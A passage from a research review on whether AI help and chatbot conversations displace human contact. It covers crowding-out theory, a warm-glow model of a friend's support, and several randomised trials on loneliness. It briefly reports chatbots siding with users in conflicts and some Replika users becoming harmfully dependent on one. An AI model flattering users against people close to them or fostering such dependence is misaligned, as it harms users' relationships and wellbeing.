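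The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine got the opposite result when it began fining parents in 2013 for collecting children late from its 32 after-school centres. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, point out that the town had involved parents in designing the scheme and stressed the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine also rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort, so parents had little reason to conclude that a small payment was the worst that could happen. The comparison is between two years in one town, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

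*Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019) found better evidence that a fine can work like a price. The researchers paid people in advance to do a task. Anyone who didn't do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Making them pay their partner a fine didn't change average performance, because self-interested people did more of the work while people who generally cared about others' outcomes did less. When the fine went to the experimenter instead, so that it could not be seen as compensation, the people who cared about others became more likely to do the task.

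If the same holds in families, the relatives who cut back could be the most devoted ones, and an average would not show it.

### When a reward backfires

Frey and Jegen argue that a reward or penalty weakens people's own motivation when they feel that it controls them, and strengthens it when they feel that it supports them. One of their examples is a 1993 survey by Frey and Oberholzer-Gee in a Swiss region that was a possible site for a nuclear waste repository. In the survey, 50.8% of residents said they would accept the repository in their own community. When residents were told that parliament would also pay each of them between 2,500 and 7,500 francs a year, acceptance fell to 24.6%, and the size of the payment made no significant difference. These payments were large for households whose median income was 5,250 francs a month.

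The money may have made acceptance feel less like a civic duty. But residents may also have taken such large compensation as a sign that the facility was more dangerous than they had thought. The offer was also hypothetical, and people might respond differently to a real payment.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, use a model that explains why small payments can do harm while larger ones work. In simplified form, the motive to help when there is a payment is

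motive = s + λ(1 + c + ms)

Here s is the payment and λ is how willing the person is to help for nothing. The term c is how much being paid at all changes that willingness, and m is the further change for each unit paid. Without a payment, the motive is λ.

Suppose a man clears the snow from an elderly neighbour's path, with λ = 10. Being paid makes it feel like a job, so c = −0.3, and for simplicity m = 0. If the neighbour's son pays him 2, his original motive shrinks to 7 and the payment adds 2, so his total motive falls from 10 to 9. If the son pays him 5, the total rises to 12. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite an experiment that found this pattern when people said how willing they would be to help a stranger load a sofa into a van. A small payment made them much less willing than no payment, while a moderate one made them more willing. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimate that the mere presence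 of money reduced willingness by 27%.

Paying people to help can increase how much they help while reducing their generosity. In one experiment, 192 German students could contribute to a common fund. Without a bonus, they gave an average of 37 units, 12 more than purely selfish people would have given. A large bonus for the top contributor raised the average to 53, but that was only 3 more than selfish people would have given with the same bonus.

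Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 economic experiments and found that incentives strengthened people's social motives in 31% of the studies, though weakening was more common. The most frequent explanation, consistent with 49% of the studies, was that an incentive changed how people understood their situation and how they thought they ought to behave. In 29%, the incentive may have revealed something unwelcome about the person who set it. Neither effect obviously requires money, so there is some reason to look for both with AI assistance.

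These percentages don't measure how often payments backfire in everyday life, because the experiments were mostly games about sharing and cooperation, where payments could reduce generosity that people already had. *Theory and evidence in psychology and economics about motivation crowding out*, a later survey, calls the practical importance of the effect controversial. Kranton (2017), in *The Devil is in the Details*, says that most work shows incentives leading to worse social outcomes, but that the mechanism "remains largely hidden".

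### Paying relatives to care

If payment weakens the motive to help, relatives who are paid for care might provide less of it, or stop when the wages end. The best test of paying relatives is Cash and Counseling, which Arkansas, Florida and New Jersey tried in randomised trials beginning in the late 1990s. Medicaid recipients who qualified for help at home received either the usual agency services or an allowance they could use to hire people they knew, including relatives.

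In *Easing the Burden of Caregiving*, Foster, Brown and colleagues (2005) studied the main family carers in Arkansas. Carers in the allowance group gave fewer hours of help than those in the comparison group, but they also worried less and reported less strain. The allowance could also pay for help from somebody else, so the difference in hours is not clear evidence of a weaker motive to care. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to stop the payments and see whether relatives carried on unpaid, much as Gneezy and Rustichini removed the fine. That would be hard to justify when frail people depend on the care.

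In continental Europe, cash for care is linked to more family care. This is evidence against the idea that money generally drives relatives away, though some may now help only because they are paid. A payment may also feel like recognition to a daughter who has been caring for years, and may let her work fewer hours elsewhere.

Payment seems to have had a worse effect on volunteers. Frey and Jegen describe a study of Swiss volunteers in which larger payments increased the hours they worked, but being paid at all reduced those hours by about four. At the median payment, volunteers worked less than they would have unpaid. Volunteers can stop visiting a lonely person more easily than relatives can, so evidence on relatives may understate the risk to volunteer visiting schemes.

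### A friend who learns that AI is helping

AI help can lead a friend to give less, even if no one pays her and she cares as much as before. The model in Andreoni (1990), *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, can be used to work out how much less. In this model, a pure altruist cares only about the total amount of help others receive, whoever gives it. An impure altruist also gets satisfaction from giving, which Andreoni calls a "warm glow".

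Suppose Ana wants her friend Tom, who is getting divorced, to have 10 units of support a week. A unit might be a half-hour conversation, and so far Ana has provided all 10. Then Tom starts talking to an AI companion, which supplies 4 units. If Ana is a pure altruist, she now gives 6, because Tom still gets 10. Her support falls by as much as the AI supplies, so the crowd-out rate is 100%, even though she wants the same thing for Tom as before.

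Now suppose Ana also likes to give 10 units herself. Assume that her dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from each of the two targets, her own contribution and Tom's total. She then gives

g = 10 − a/(1 + w)

where a is what the AI supplies and w is the weight she puts on her own giving relative to Tom's total. If w = 0, she gives 6, as before. If she cares equally about both, w = 1 and she gives 8. Tom gets 12 units in all, and the crowd-out rate falls to 50%.

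The formula is much simpler than Andreoni's model, but it illustrates his conclusion that outside help only partly replaces gifts from people who enjoy giving. That fits the evidence on paid care, where an extra paid hour rarely seems to replace a full hour of family care. However, Kotchen and Wagner, in *Crowding In with Impure Altruism*, show that under more general assumptions a warm glow can make crowding out smaller or larger, so Ana's 8 units are only one possible outcome.

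Both calculations also assume that Ana considers a conversation with AI as good as one with her. People generally value support from AI less than support from a person when they know its source. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact*, found that messages written by AI made recipients feel more heard than messages written by people, but that recipients felt less heard when they learned a message came from AI.

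*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the label more thoroughly, in nine studies with 6,282 participants. People described an emotional situation and received an AI-written reply, which the researchers labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. Participants rated the replies labelled as human as more empathic and supportive. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, and was smaller for those that mainly showed understanding. Because the same system wrote the replies under both labels, better models won't necessarily remove this gap.

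If Ana takes the same view and counts each AI unit as half of one of hers, she cuts back less:

| What Ana gives after AI supplies 4 units | An AI unit counts in full | An AI unit counts as half |
|---|---|---|
| She cares only about Tom's total | 6 | 8 |
| She cares equally about giving | 8 | 9 |

Rubin and colleagues asked people about support they received themselves, and a friend or relative may judge that support differently. Ana has not read Tom's conversations, so she might assume he is getting 8 full units when he is getting only 4. As a pure altruist, she would then give 2, leaving Tom with 6 units instead of the 10 she wants for him. Mark Clyde similarly misjudged how much of his visits a falls detector could replace.

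### Asking a person when AI would do

Tom may also lose help because he stops asking for it. Andreoni and Payne (2013) note in *Charitable Giving* that people rarely give to charity unless somebody asks them. Friends need less prompting to help, and Ana may ring Tom because she knows about the divorce. But she can't help with a lease he doesn't understand or a bad night unless he tells her about it.

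When AI is available, asking a person may start to feel like an imposition. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that people follow a rule of accepting unpaid help "with restraint" and only when they need it. If ChatGPT can explain the lease to Tom, he may think that he no longer needs Ana's help and that asking her would waste her evening. She might have enjoyed the evening and told him about her own problems, but he won't find that out unless he asks.

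AI can also make it easier to refuse a request for help. People agree to requests partly because saying no is unpleasant. If Tom asks a busy friend about his lease, she can now reply "have you tried asking ChatGPT?" without seeming unkind, and might even think she is being helpful. After a few such replies, Tom may stop asking her for help, even with things AI can't do, such as driving him to the hospital.

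The effect could go the other way. Someone who takes small questions to AI may feel he has tried his friends' patience less, and so find it easier to ask them for help with something serious. People would then ask each other for help less often but spend as much time giving it, or more.

### Help that takes no effort

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes observe that few economists give their friends money for the holidays, even though in theory it is the perfect gift because the recipient can choose what to buy. A present shows that the giver has thought about the recipient, which money does not. Help can show this too. A colleague's two-page letter about someone's dead father is comforting partly because it took her an hour to write.

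If she could have produced the same two pages in a minute with AI, the letter is weaker evidence that she cares. In the experiments by Rubin and colleagues, participants who suspected that AI had helped write a reply labelled as human found it less empathic and supportive. Such suspicion could hurt even people who don't use AI, since a recipient may doubt a letter that the sender wrote herself.

Some givers may write less, because a careful letter no longer earns the gratitude it used to, and gratitude is probably part of the warm glow. Others may switch to help that AI can't produce, such as bringing a meal or sitting with someone at a funeral. People would then send each other fewer kind messages but spend more time together. The label experiments can't show which response is more common, because they measured how recipients felt about a message and not what senders did next.

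### The missing experiments on givers

No published experiment seems to directly test whether friends or relatives help less once they know that someone has AI support. A simple laboratory version could ask participants to read about a stranger's problem and write a supportive message, after telling half of them that the stranger was also getting a reply from AI. If that half wrote shorter messages or more often declined to write, Andreoni's model would have some support. But people may treat a stranger in a study very differently from an old friend.

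A longer trial among friends or relatives could also withdraw the AI, to test whether people gave less because less help was needed or because they had become less willing to give it. If Ana gave less only because Tom had other support, she should return to 10 units as soon as she learns he has lost it. If she has come to think of his troubles as something software handles, she may stay at 6. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes illustrate the same distinction with their own diet. They began eating much more pasta after moving to Italy, and only what they ate back in Bogotá or Santa Fe would show whether their tastes had changed or they had just been following local custom.

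## Whether personal conversations with AI reduce human contact

No experiment has tested whether people help someone less once that person has a chatbot, but five randomised trials have tested how chatbots affect the people who use them. Participants talked to an AI about themselves or for company, for periods ranging from 15 minutes to four weeks. The results look contradictory. One trial found that a chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as a person did. Two found no clear effect, one found the chatbot no better than a diary, and the largest found that people became lonelier and ate dinner alone more often.

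The findings conflict in large part because researchers compared the AI with different things and waited different lengths of time after a conversation to ask people how lonely they felt. Most researchers measured loneliness but not social contact, so they could easily have missed people seeing less of their friends.

### Relief after fifteen minutes

The most favourable results for AI come from short sessions. De Freitas and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, asked people how lonely they felt right after about 15 minutes with a chatbot. The chatbot reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube videos did, and about as much as talking to another person. That person was presumably a stranger, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot is as good as a close friend or relative. The version published in 2026 also draws on user reviews of companion apps, but describes that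 evidence as correlational.

The researchers built their own chatbots and varied how they behaved. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* reports that a deliberately useless bot had no effect on loneliness, a helpful but unempathetic one reduced it slightly, and a warm, friendly one reduced it most. Having something to type into was therefore not enough by itself to relieve loneliness. How much people felt heard explained more of the reduction than how well the chatbot performed.

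In another experiment, people talked with the chatbot for 15 minutes every day for a week. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an article for an app maker, reports that 922 people completed the experiment. Those who talked to the chatbot were significantly less lonely than the control group on four of the seven days. De Freitas and colleagues say the effect of much longer use is still unknown.

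The experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and today's models might relieve loneliness more. But the experiments didn't test whether people saw more or less of other people afterwards. Someone who feels less lonely after talking to an AI may no longer want to ring a friend, or may be in a better mood to do it.

### Four weeks with different versions of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 adults for four weeks. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Participants had to talk to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and also to a type of topic. Some people could talk about anything, some got a personal prompt each day, such as what they were most grateful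 for, and others got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can show whether one way of using it is better than another, but not whether using it is better than not using it. Across the whole sample, loneliness and socialising fell slightly over the month. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have caused this, which they couldn't check without a group that didn't use a chatbot.

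The first version of the paper reported some small differences between the groups. At equal amounts of use, people with a voice chatbot were a little less lonely than those who typed, and people with personal prompts were a little lonelier than those who chose their own topics. In the later version, Moen reports, the assigned conditions made no significant difference. (A trial by Kirk and colleagues varied something else, how hard the AI tried to build a bond with the user.)

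The trial's better-known finding did not come from random assignment. People who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT were lonelier (β = 0.03) and socialised less (β = −0.05) at the end of the month than people who used it less, after adjusting for their starting levels. A β of zero would mean no link. Heavier use was more strongly linked to emotional dependence on the chatbot (β = 0.10).

These links don't show that the extra time caused the harm, since a break-up in the second week could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to ChatGPT. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start doesn't account for later events.

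The random assignment provides a weak check on whether time with ChatGPT makes people lonelier. People with the expressive voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those who typed. If time with ChatGPT made people much lonelier, the voice group should have ended up lonelier than the typing group, and it did not. But the difference in use was less than two minutes a day, and a voice may affect people in other ways that offset the effect of the extra time.

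Participants also averaged only 5.3 minutes of use a day, hardly more than the required minimum, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. Nearly three quarters of participants had never used a companion chatbot such as Replika. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who spend their evenings talking to one.

### Replika against word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, did include a group without AI. They randomly assigned 183 people recruited online to either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The word games had the same daily minimum and also involved typing on a screen, but provided no company, so any difference between the groups should come from the companionship.

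The researchers measured loneliness with a 20-item scale and social health, which includes a sense of belonging in the community, with an 18-item scale. They found no significant overall effect on either, or on how people rated their daily task's effect on their relationships.

With so few people, though, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. A simple comparison of two groups of about 90 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 SD or more. Adjusting for people's starting scores makes smaller differences detectable, but not nearly as small as the 0.06 SD the French trial was designed to detect. If Replika made people lonelier by 0.1 SD, Guingrich and Graziano would probably have missed it.

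A more detailed analysis found that the Replika users who most wanted company tended to see the chatbot as more human, and that those who saw it as more human reported a greater impact on their social lives. Guingrich and Graziano call this a possible cause for concern. However, participants rated the chatbot's effect on a scale from harmful to helpful, and the impact score counts only how far each answer was from the midpoint. Someone who thought Replika had helped their relationships could therefore get the same score as someone who thought it had harmed them.

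People who rate such effects also have to guess what would have happened otherwise. Comparing the two groups would give a better answer, but only if someone counted how often the people in each group met others.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that when researchers contacted participants again four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot, Replika. This offers some reassurance that trying an AI companion won't lead to years of heavy use. But participants used Replika because the researchers paid them to, and people who look for a companion app on their own may be much more likely to keep using it.

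### A chatbot against a fellow student

Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, compared AI with a real person over two weeks rather than a single session. They recruited 296 first-semester university students, at a time when many people have left old friends behind and not yet made new ones. Some students texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, some texted a chatbot designed to be highly supportive, and some wrote a one-sentence diary entry.

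The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student, and by about 2% both among those who texted a chatbot and among those who wrote in a diary. With about 100 students in each group, the trial could have missed a small difference between the chatbot and the diary.

PsyPost reports that students felt less negative right after texting the chatbot, much like those who had texted a person, but that these improvements did not make them less lonely by the end of the study. This supports De Freitas and colleagues' finding of immediate relief, but also shows why that relief may not predict how lonely people feel weeks later.

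#### Giving as well as receiving

Texting with a stranger eased students' loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, even though the chatbot expressed more empathy, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Students were more likely to express empathy in return when they were talking to a person.

Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, thinks this reciprocity explains the result. With a chatbot, she said, "you never have the chance to give something back." If one new student tells another that he failed a test, she can console him, and he can do the same when she says she is homesick. This gives both of them some reason to feel that they matter to someone. A chatbot can console him about the test, but it has no troubles that he could help with in return.

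If Li is right, Ana also loses something when Tom talks to an AI companion about his divorce instead of to her. She misses the chance to support him, and supporting him may be part of what keeps her from being lonely. Researchers would not detect this effect in a trial where they question only Tom.

But the trial did not test reciprocity directly, because a fellow student differs from a chatbot in many other ways. She attends the same lectures, may have useful local advice, and might meet her partner for coffee. Students with a human partner were the most likely to keep up the routine after the study ended, which suggests that some had simply made a friend. To isolate reciprocity, researchers could ask some human partners to listen and encourage but never mention their own problems. If students with these partners remained as lonely as the chatbot users, Li's explanation would be much more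 convincing.

Some AI companions make users feel needed. Fang and colleagues cite research on Replika users who felt that the chatbot had needs and emotions they had to look after, and who could become emotionally dependent on it in harmful ways. Feeling needed by a chatbot may therefore be a poor substitute for being needed by a friend, though that research did not compare the two.

The students who texted a peer had more human contact because the researchers had given them someone to text. Their improvement shows that such contact is valuable, but not that the chatbot users lost any. The chatbot users may have seen their flatmates as much as they would have without the chatbot.

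### The French trial

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports by far the largest of the five trials, with 12,365 French adults. It was also the only trial that both included a group carrying on as usual and counted how often people were with others. The researchers published their outcomes and planned analysis before the trial began, so they could not later pick the outcomes that looked worst for AI.

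A polling company recruited people from its online panel and randomly assigned half of them to have at least one conversation a day for 28 days with an AI of their choice about their personal life, such as their day, feelings, goals or worries. The instructions in the trial's *Questionnaire* allowed the conversation to be as short or as long as they liked, and offered a video to anyone who didn't know how to use a chatbot. The researchers never saw the conversations. Participants counted the days on which they had one and reported the total at the end.

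The control group used AI as they normally would. They also kept a daily record, noting whether they had talked to an AI about personal matters, so keeping a record for four weeks can't explain a difference between the groups. Both groups went through the same weeks of winter, so the trial avoids the problem that Fang and colleagues had with holidays and seasons.

#### What changed

The treatment led people to use AI substantially more for social and emotional purposes. By the end, the treatment group was lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group, and ate dinner alone more often. Fréget and colleagues describe the effects as adverse in every outcome category.

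Osmonbekov reports that people nevertheless rated the conversations as pleasant, and on average as more pleasant than control participants rated theirs. A company that asked these users to rate its chatbot would have received good scores even though the group was becoming lonelier.

Osmonbekov also reports that the treatment group spent less time in person with friends and family. But the questionnaire counted meetings with people from outside the household, not hours, so the finding is presumably that people met less often. Someone who went from seeing her cousin twice a week for half an hour to seeing him once a week for three hours would count as having less contact.

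Dinners are a useful measure because people can recall how many times they ate alone last week more easily than how many hours they spent with others. *Les Malheurs du dîneur solitaire* (Prati and Senik, 2026), a study of French survey data, found that the number of meals people shared was strongly correlated with their life satisfaction, happiness, depression and loneliness. Senik is also one of the three researchers behind the trial. The correlation doesn't show that eating together makes people happier, since unhappy people may also get fewer invitations, but it suggests that shared meals are important to measure.

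Counting dinners also covers people who live together, whom the question about meetings leaves out. If a husband eats at his desk while talking to ChatGPT, the count would include the meal he missed with his wife.

#### How large and how certain the effects are

The abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size, and in a trial this large even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. With around 10,000 to 12,000 people, the researchers could reliably detect a shift of 0.05 or 0.06 SD. Suppose the number of dinners people eat alone each week has a standard deviation of 2.5. A shift of 0.06 SD would then be 0.15 dinners a week, or one extra dinner alone about every seven weeks, which few people would notice. But an average of 0.15 could also mean that three people in twenty ate one more dinner alone every week while the rest saw no change, and among a million users it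 would add up to 150,000 more dinners eaten alone each week.

Testing many outcomes also increases the risk of a false positive. The plan listed twelve measures of well-being, relationships and contact. If AI conversations affected none of them, twelve independent tests would still have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant result at the usual 5% level.

Fréget and colleagues planned to deal with this using the Romano–Wolf procedure. It resamples the data many times to estimate how large the biggest difference among several outcomes tends to be by chance, and a result counts only if it exceeds that size. The procedure then sets that outcome aside and repeats the test for the next one. They applied it separately to well-being, relationships and contact, so the dinners result had to pass when tested together with lunches and meetings, but not with all twelve measures.

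The results as a whole are unlikely to be due to chance, since loneliness, life satisfaction and mood all got worse and people ate dinner alone more often. The individual outcomes are less certain, because an adverse effect in every category doesn't mean that every outcome in it remained significant after the correction. Dinners are the only one of the three measures of contact mentioned in the abstract, so the increase in dinners alone is the safest finding and the fall in meetings with friends is more tentative.

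Dropouts could also distort the comparison. People with busy social lives might be the first to give up on talking to an AI every day for four weeks and skip the final survey. The people left in the treatment group would then eat alone more often, even if AI had changed nobody's habits. In a pilot with 1,000 people, the two groups were equally likely to finish, and the main analysis adjusts for how often each person ate alone at the start. Neither rules the problem out, because different kinds of people could still drop out of each group.

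Participants also reported all of the outcomes themselves, and they knew which group they were in. They were told the survey was about how people use AI and then asked about loneliness, so some may have guessed what it was testing. It is unclear how this would affect their answers, since some people expect AI to help and others have read warnings about it. A count of dinners is less easily biased than a rating of loneliness, but someone in low spirits may still remember less social contact than they had.

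### Talking to AI or dwelling on problems

The most serious difficulty in interpreting the French trial is that its control group had no daily task that made them think about their lives. The treatment combined daily self-reflection with the use of an AI, and either could have caused the harm.

Fréget and colleagues anticipated this in their plan, where they thought that daily conversations about personal matters might lead people to ruminate, or go over problems repeatedly without resolving them. People who talk to AI by choice can skip a day when nothing is wrong, but a participant who has agreed to discuss his life every evening may look for problems to discuss. After twenty-eight evenings, he may think his job is worse than he did before the study.

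Rumination could also explain why he turns down dinners. If he feels worse, he may decline an invitation he would otherwise have accepted, even though the AI has not replaced anyone's company. He might also have declined it after a month of writing the same thoughts in a notebook.

If dwelling on personal matters makes people lonelier, participants in the Fang trial who got personal prompts should have ended up lonelier than the others. The first version of the paper found that they were slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics, but the later version found no significant effect of topic assignment. This is some evidence against rumination as the explanation. However, there were only about 330 people per topic, and being asked what one is grateful for is not much like being asked about one's worries.

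Diary writers and chatbot users in the Li trial became less lonely by about the same small amount, which suggests the AI itself made little difference. But writing one sentence a day gives people little chance to brood, and new students differ from French adults in general.

Unlike a diary, an AI can also take the user's side in a conflict. A woman who is annoyed that her sister forgot her birthday may realize, while writing in a diary, that her sister has had a hard month. If she tells a chatbot instead, it may agree that she deserves better, and she may then skip Friday's dinner with her sister. In their plan, Fréget and colleagues raise this as a possible explanation for reduced contact, in addition to people finding AI more convenient than company. Their survey asked people who had discussed a conflict with an AI to rate how far it had taken their side, from zero to ten. If the loss of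 contact were concentrated among people who gave high scores, the AI's replies would be a more likely cause than reflection alone.

Whether the harm comes from rumination or from the chatbot matters a great deal in judging whether AI takes the place of people. If a notebook has the same effect, the trial is evidence about daily introspection and provides little evidence about AI. The distinction makes little difference to someone deciding whether to confide in ChatGPT every evening, since she would be exposed to both.

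A trial with a third group could separate the two explanations. This group would write privately about the same kinds of topics for as long as the treatment group talks to AI. If the AI group still ate alone more often than the writers, something about the AI would be the cause. Until someone runs that trial, the French result is good evidence that asking people to have daily personal conversations with AI makes them somewhat lonelier, and weaker evidence that AI displaces human company.

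### How the comparison changes the answer

The five trials conflict much less when one looks at what the AI was up against and when people reported how lonely they felt:

| Trial | AI compared with | When people reported loneliness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute sessions | YouTube videos | Straight afterwards | Less lonely with AI |
| 15-minute sessions | Another person | Straight afterwards | About equal |
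| Daily sessions for a week | Control group | After each day's session | Less lonely with AI on 4 of 7 days |
| ChatGPT users | Other versions of ChatGPT | After 4 weeks | No significant difference |
| Replika users | Word games | Over 21 days | No significant difference |
| New students | One-sentence diary | After 2 weeks | About equal |
| New students | A fellow student | After 2 weeks | Lonelier with AI |
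| French adults | Life as usual | After 4 weeks | Lonelier with AI |

Talking to a chatbot can relieve loneliness more than watching videos for 15 minutes, but over two weeks it can be no better than keeping a diary and worse than texting a person. These findings are compatible because they compare chatbots with different activities, so none of them alone shows that AI cures loneliness or that it is useless.

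A chatbot did as well as a person in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment but worse than one in Li's, probably because Li's lasted longer. In fifteen minutes, a chatbot that listens well may do as well as a stranger. Over two weeks, another student can learn about a failed test and ask how the resit went. Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, told Osmonbekov that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people a sense of being known by another person. People can feel heard in a single conversation without feeling known, and being known may matter more in the long run.

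The other two trials are harder to reconcile. People who talked to a chatbot daily for a week were often less lonely than the control group, while French adults who did so for four weeks were lonelier. Both control groups were people who had not been asked to talk to an AI. But De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt just after a conversation, while the French trial measured how lonely they had been over the past two weeks. The same person could truthfully report feeling better after a chat and still report having been lonely over those two weeks. Both patterns appeared in Li's trial, where students were in better moods after each chat but were no less lonely than the diary writers at the end.

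The length of the trials or the kind of AI might also explain the difference. The novelty of a chatbot may wear off after a week. De Freitas and colleagues also designed their chatbot to be warm, while the French participants used whatever tool they liked. A trial that asked people about their loneliness both right after each conversation and at the end of the month would show whether the timing of the question is enough to explain the difference.

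### Which trials measured contact

Very little of this evidence measures human contact directly. De Freitas and colleagues measured how lonely people felt, and Li and colleagues' main results concern loneliness and mood. Guingrich and Graziano asked people whether their daily task had helped or harmed their relationships, which measures their opinion rather than how much contact they had. The finding that Replika had no overall effect therefore does not show whether users saw fewer people, more people or the same number.

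Fang and colleagues came closer by using a questionnaire on how much people socialised with family and friends, scored from zero to five. Scores fell slightly across the whole sample, but without an AI-free group, the study can't show whether ChatGPT contributed to the fall. Comparing versions of ChatGPT doesn't help, because the groups would look the same if every version reduced contact equally.

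Of the five trials, only the French one counted occasions with other people and compared them with life as usual. Its result points in the same direction as that of the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, which removed AI assistants instead of adding AI conversations.

Even the French trial can't provide a crowd-out rate, because it recorded how many days people talked to AI but not how long they talked. A small effect on dinners might still imply a high rate. Suppose people talked to AI for five minutes a day, about as long as in the Fang trial, and lost 0.15 hour-long shared dinners a week. Each week, they would have spent 35 minutes with AI and lost nine minutes with other people, a crowd-out rate of about 26%. If they talked to AI for half an hour a day and lost the same nine minutes, the rate would be about 4%.

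## Whether AI used for everyday tasks reduces human contact

Personal conversations are a small part of what people do with AI. In an analysis of ChatGPT conversations that Zhao and colleagues cite, practical guidance, information-seeking and writing together make up about 77% of use. If each of these tasks reduces human contact even slightly, the total loss could exceed the loss from AI companions.

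A man who asks ChatGPT rather than his mother about chickpeas may miss a chat with her. Small requests can also start new relationships. A woman who has just moved house could find a plumber through ChatGPT without meeting her neighbour. If she asks him to recommend one instead, she also learns his name, and he has a reason to ask her the following week whether the tap still drips.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

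The best evidence on task use is the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, which ran from May to July 2026. One group gave up AI assistants for 14 days and the control group for one day. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity. In short daily surveys, participants reported how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent socialising and working.

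The table shows how much more the 14-day group changed than the control group:

| Outcome | Difference (SD) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No, narrowly |
| Social interactions per day, from daily surveys | +0.15 | Yes |
| Time socialising per day, from daily surveys | +0.13 | No |
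| Time working per day, from daily surveys | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 | Yes |

These effects are small. A fall of 0.10 SD in loneliness would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The evidence that people met others more often is stronger than the evidence that they spent more time with them, though the gap between the groups widened on both daily measures over the two weeks. That would make sense if people needed time to change their habits.

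After losing access to AI, participants saw more people and worked about as much as before. This counts against the claim that AI frees up time for human contact. Participants' mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

### Reasons to doubt the size of the effect

Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell by about 0.1 SD, but they chose their sample size to detect an effect of at least 0.3 SD. When a trial is too small to reliably detect an effect, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large. The p-value for loneliness implies a confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the true effect could be close to zero.

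Participants also knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness and social contact, so their expectations could have influenced their answers. Having the control group abstain for a day reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because someone who has gone two weeks without AI may expect to have become more sociable. At the follow-up, the 14-day group reported spending much less time on AI than the control group (a difference of 0.43 SD), but the ChatGPT records that 326 participants agreed to share showed no significant difference. The records were too imprecise to prove that anyone had misreported, but the mismatch is a reason to be careful with the other self-reports.

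The groups also dropped out at different rates. Participants in the 14-day group earned an $80 bonus for complying, while those in the control group earned $5.71. By the end of the trial, 14% of the 14-day group and 26% of the control group had stopped answering, and by the follow-up these figures were 24% and 34%. As in the French trial, this could distort the comparison, for example if the control participants who left had the busiest social lives. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the end-of-trial results for dropout and got similar estimates, but reweighting can only correct for differences they had measured. The lower loneliness at the follow-up is less certain, since nearly 30% of the original sample was missing by then.

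(OpenAI helped to fund the payments to participants. It is hard to see how the result would help it sell ChatGPT.)

It is also unclear whether the effect came from giving up AI for tasks. Participants gave up AI for every purpose, and most had used it socially at some time. Someone who gave up both spreadsheet help and an occasional chat about a break-up might have called a friend because they no longer had the chat. A separate estimate for the fifth of participants who had never used AI socially would help settle this.

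Few participants described the mechanism that Zhao and colleagues propose. When asked how their social interactions had changed, 7.7% mentioned turning to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. That is about 20 people, if everyone who finished the trial in the 14-day group answered. Another 42% reported little or no change in their social lives. The 7.7% may be too low, because the question was not about requests for help, and people may not remember asking a colleague where a file was. Still, this result is weak support for the idea that most of the effect comes from people asking each other for help less often when they use AI.

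### Less AI or less screen time

Slightly more participants, 9.2%, said that spending less time on their devices gave them more free time or fewer distractions. If that was the main cause, giving up any absorbing website might have had a similar effect.

Trials of social media provide a comparison. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, which freed an average of 60 minutes a day. People reported spending more time watching television alone, but also more time with friends and family, and their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations. The break therefore seems to have increased social contact, although Hall, Johnson and Ross did not find that seeing friends was one of the main things people did after giving up social media.

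A later trial suggests that people may overestimate how much time they spend offline after giving up an app. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied about 35,000 people before the 2020 US election. They paid some to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and the rest for one week, much as Zhao and colleagues later did. They also tracked app use on some participants' phones. People who gave up Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day, but their total time on apps fell by only nine minutes because about three quarters of the freed time went to other apps. People who gave up Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps.

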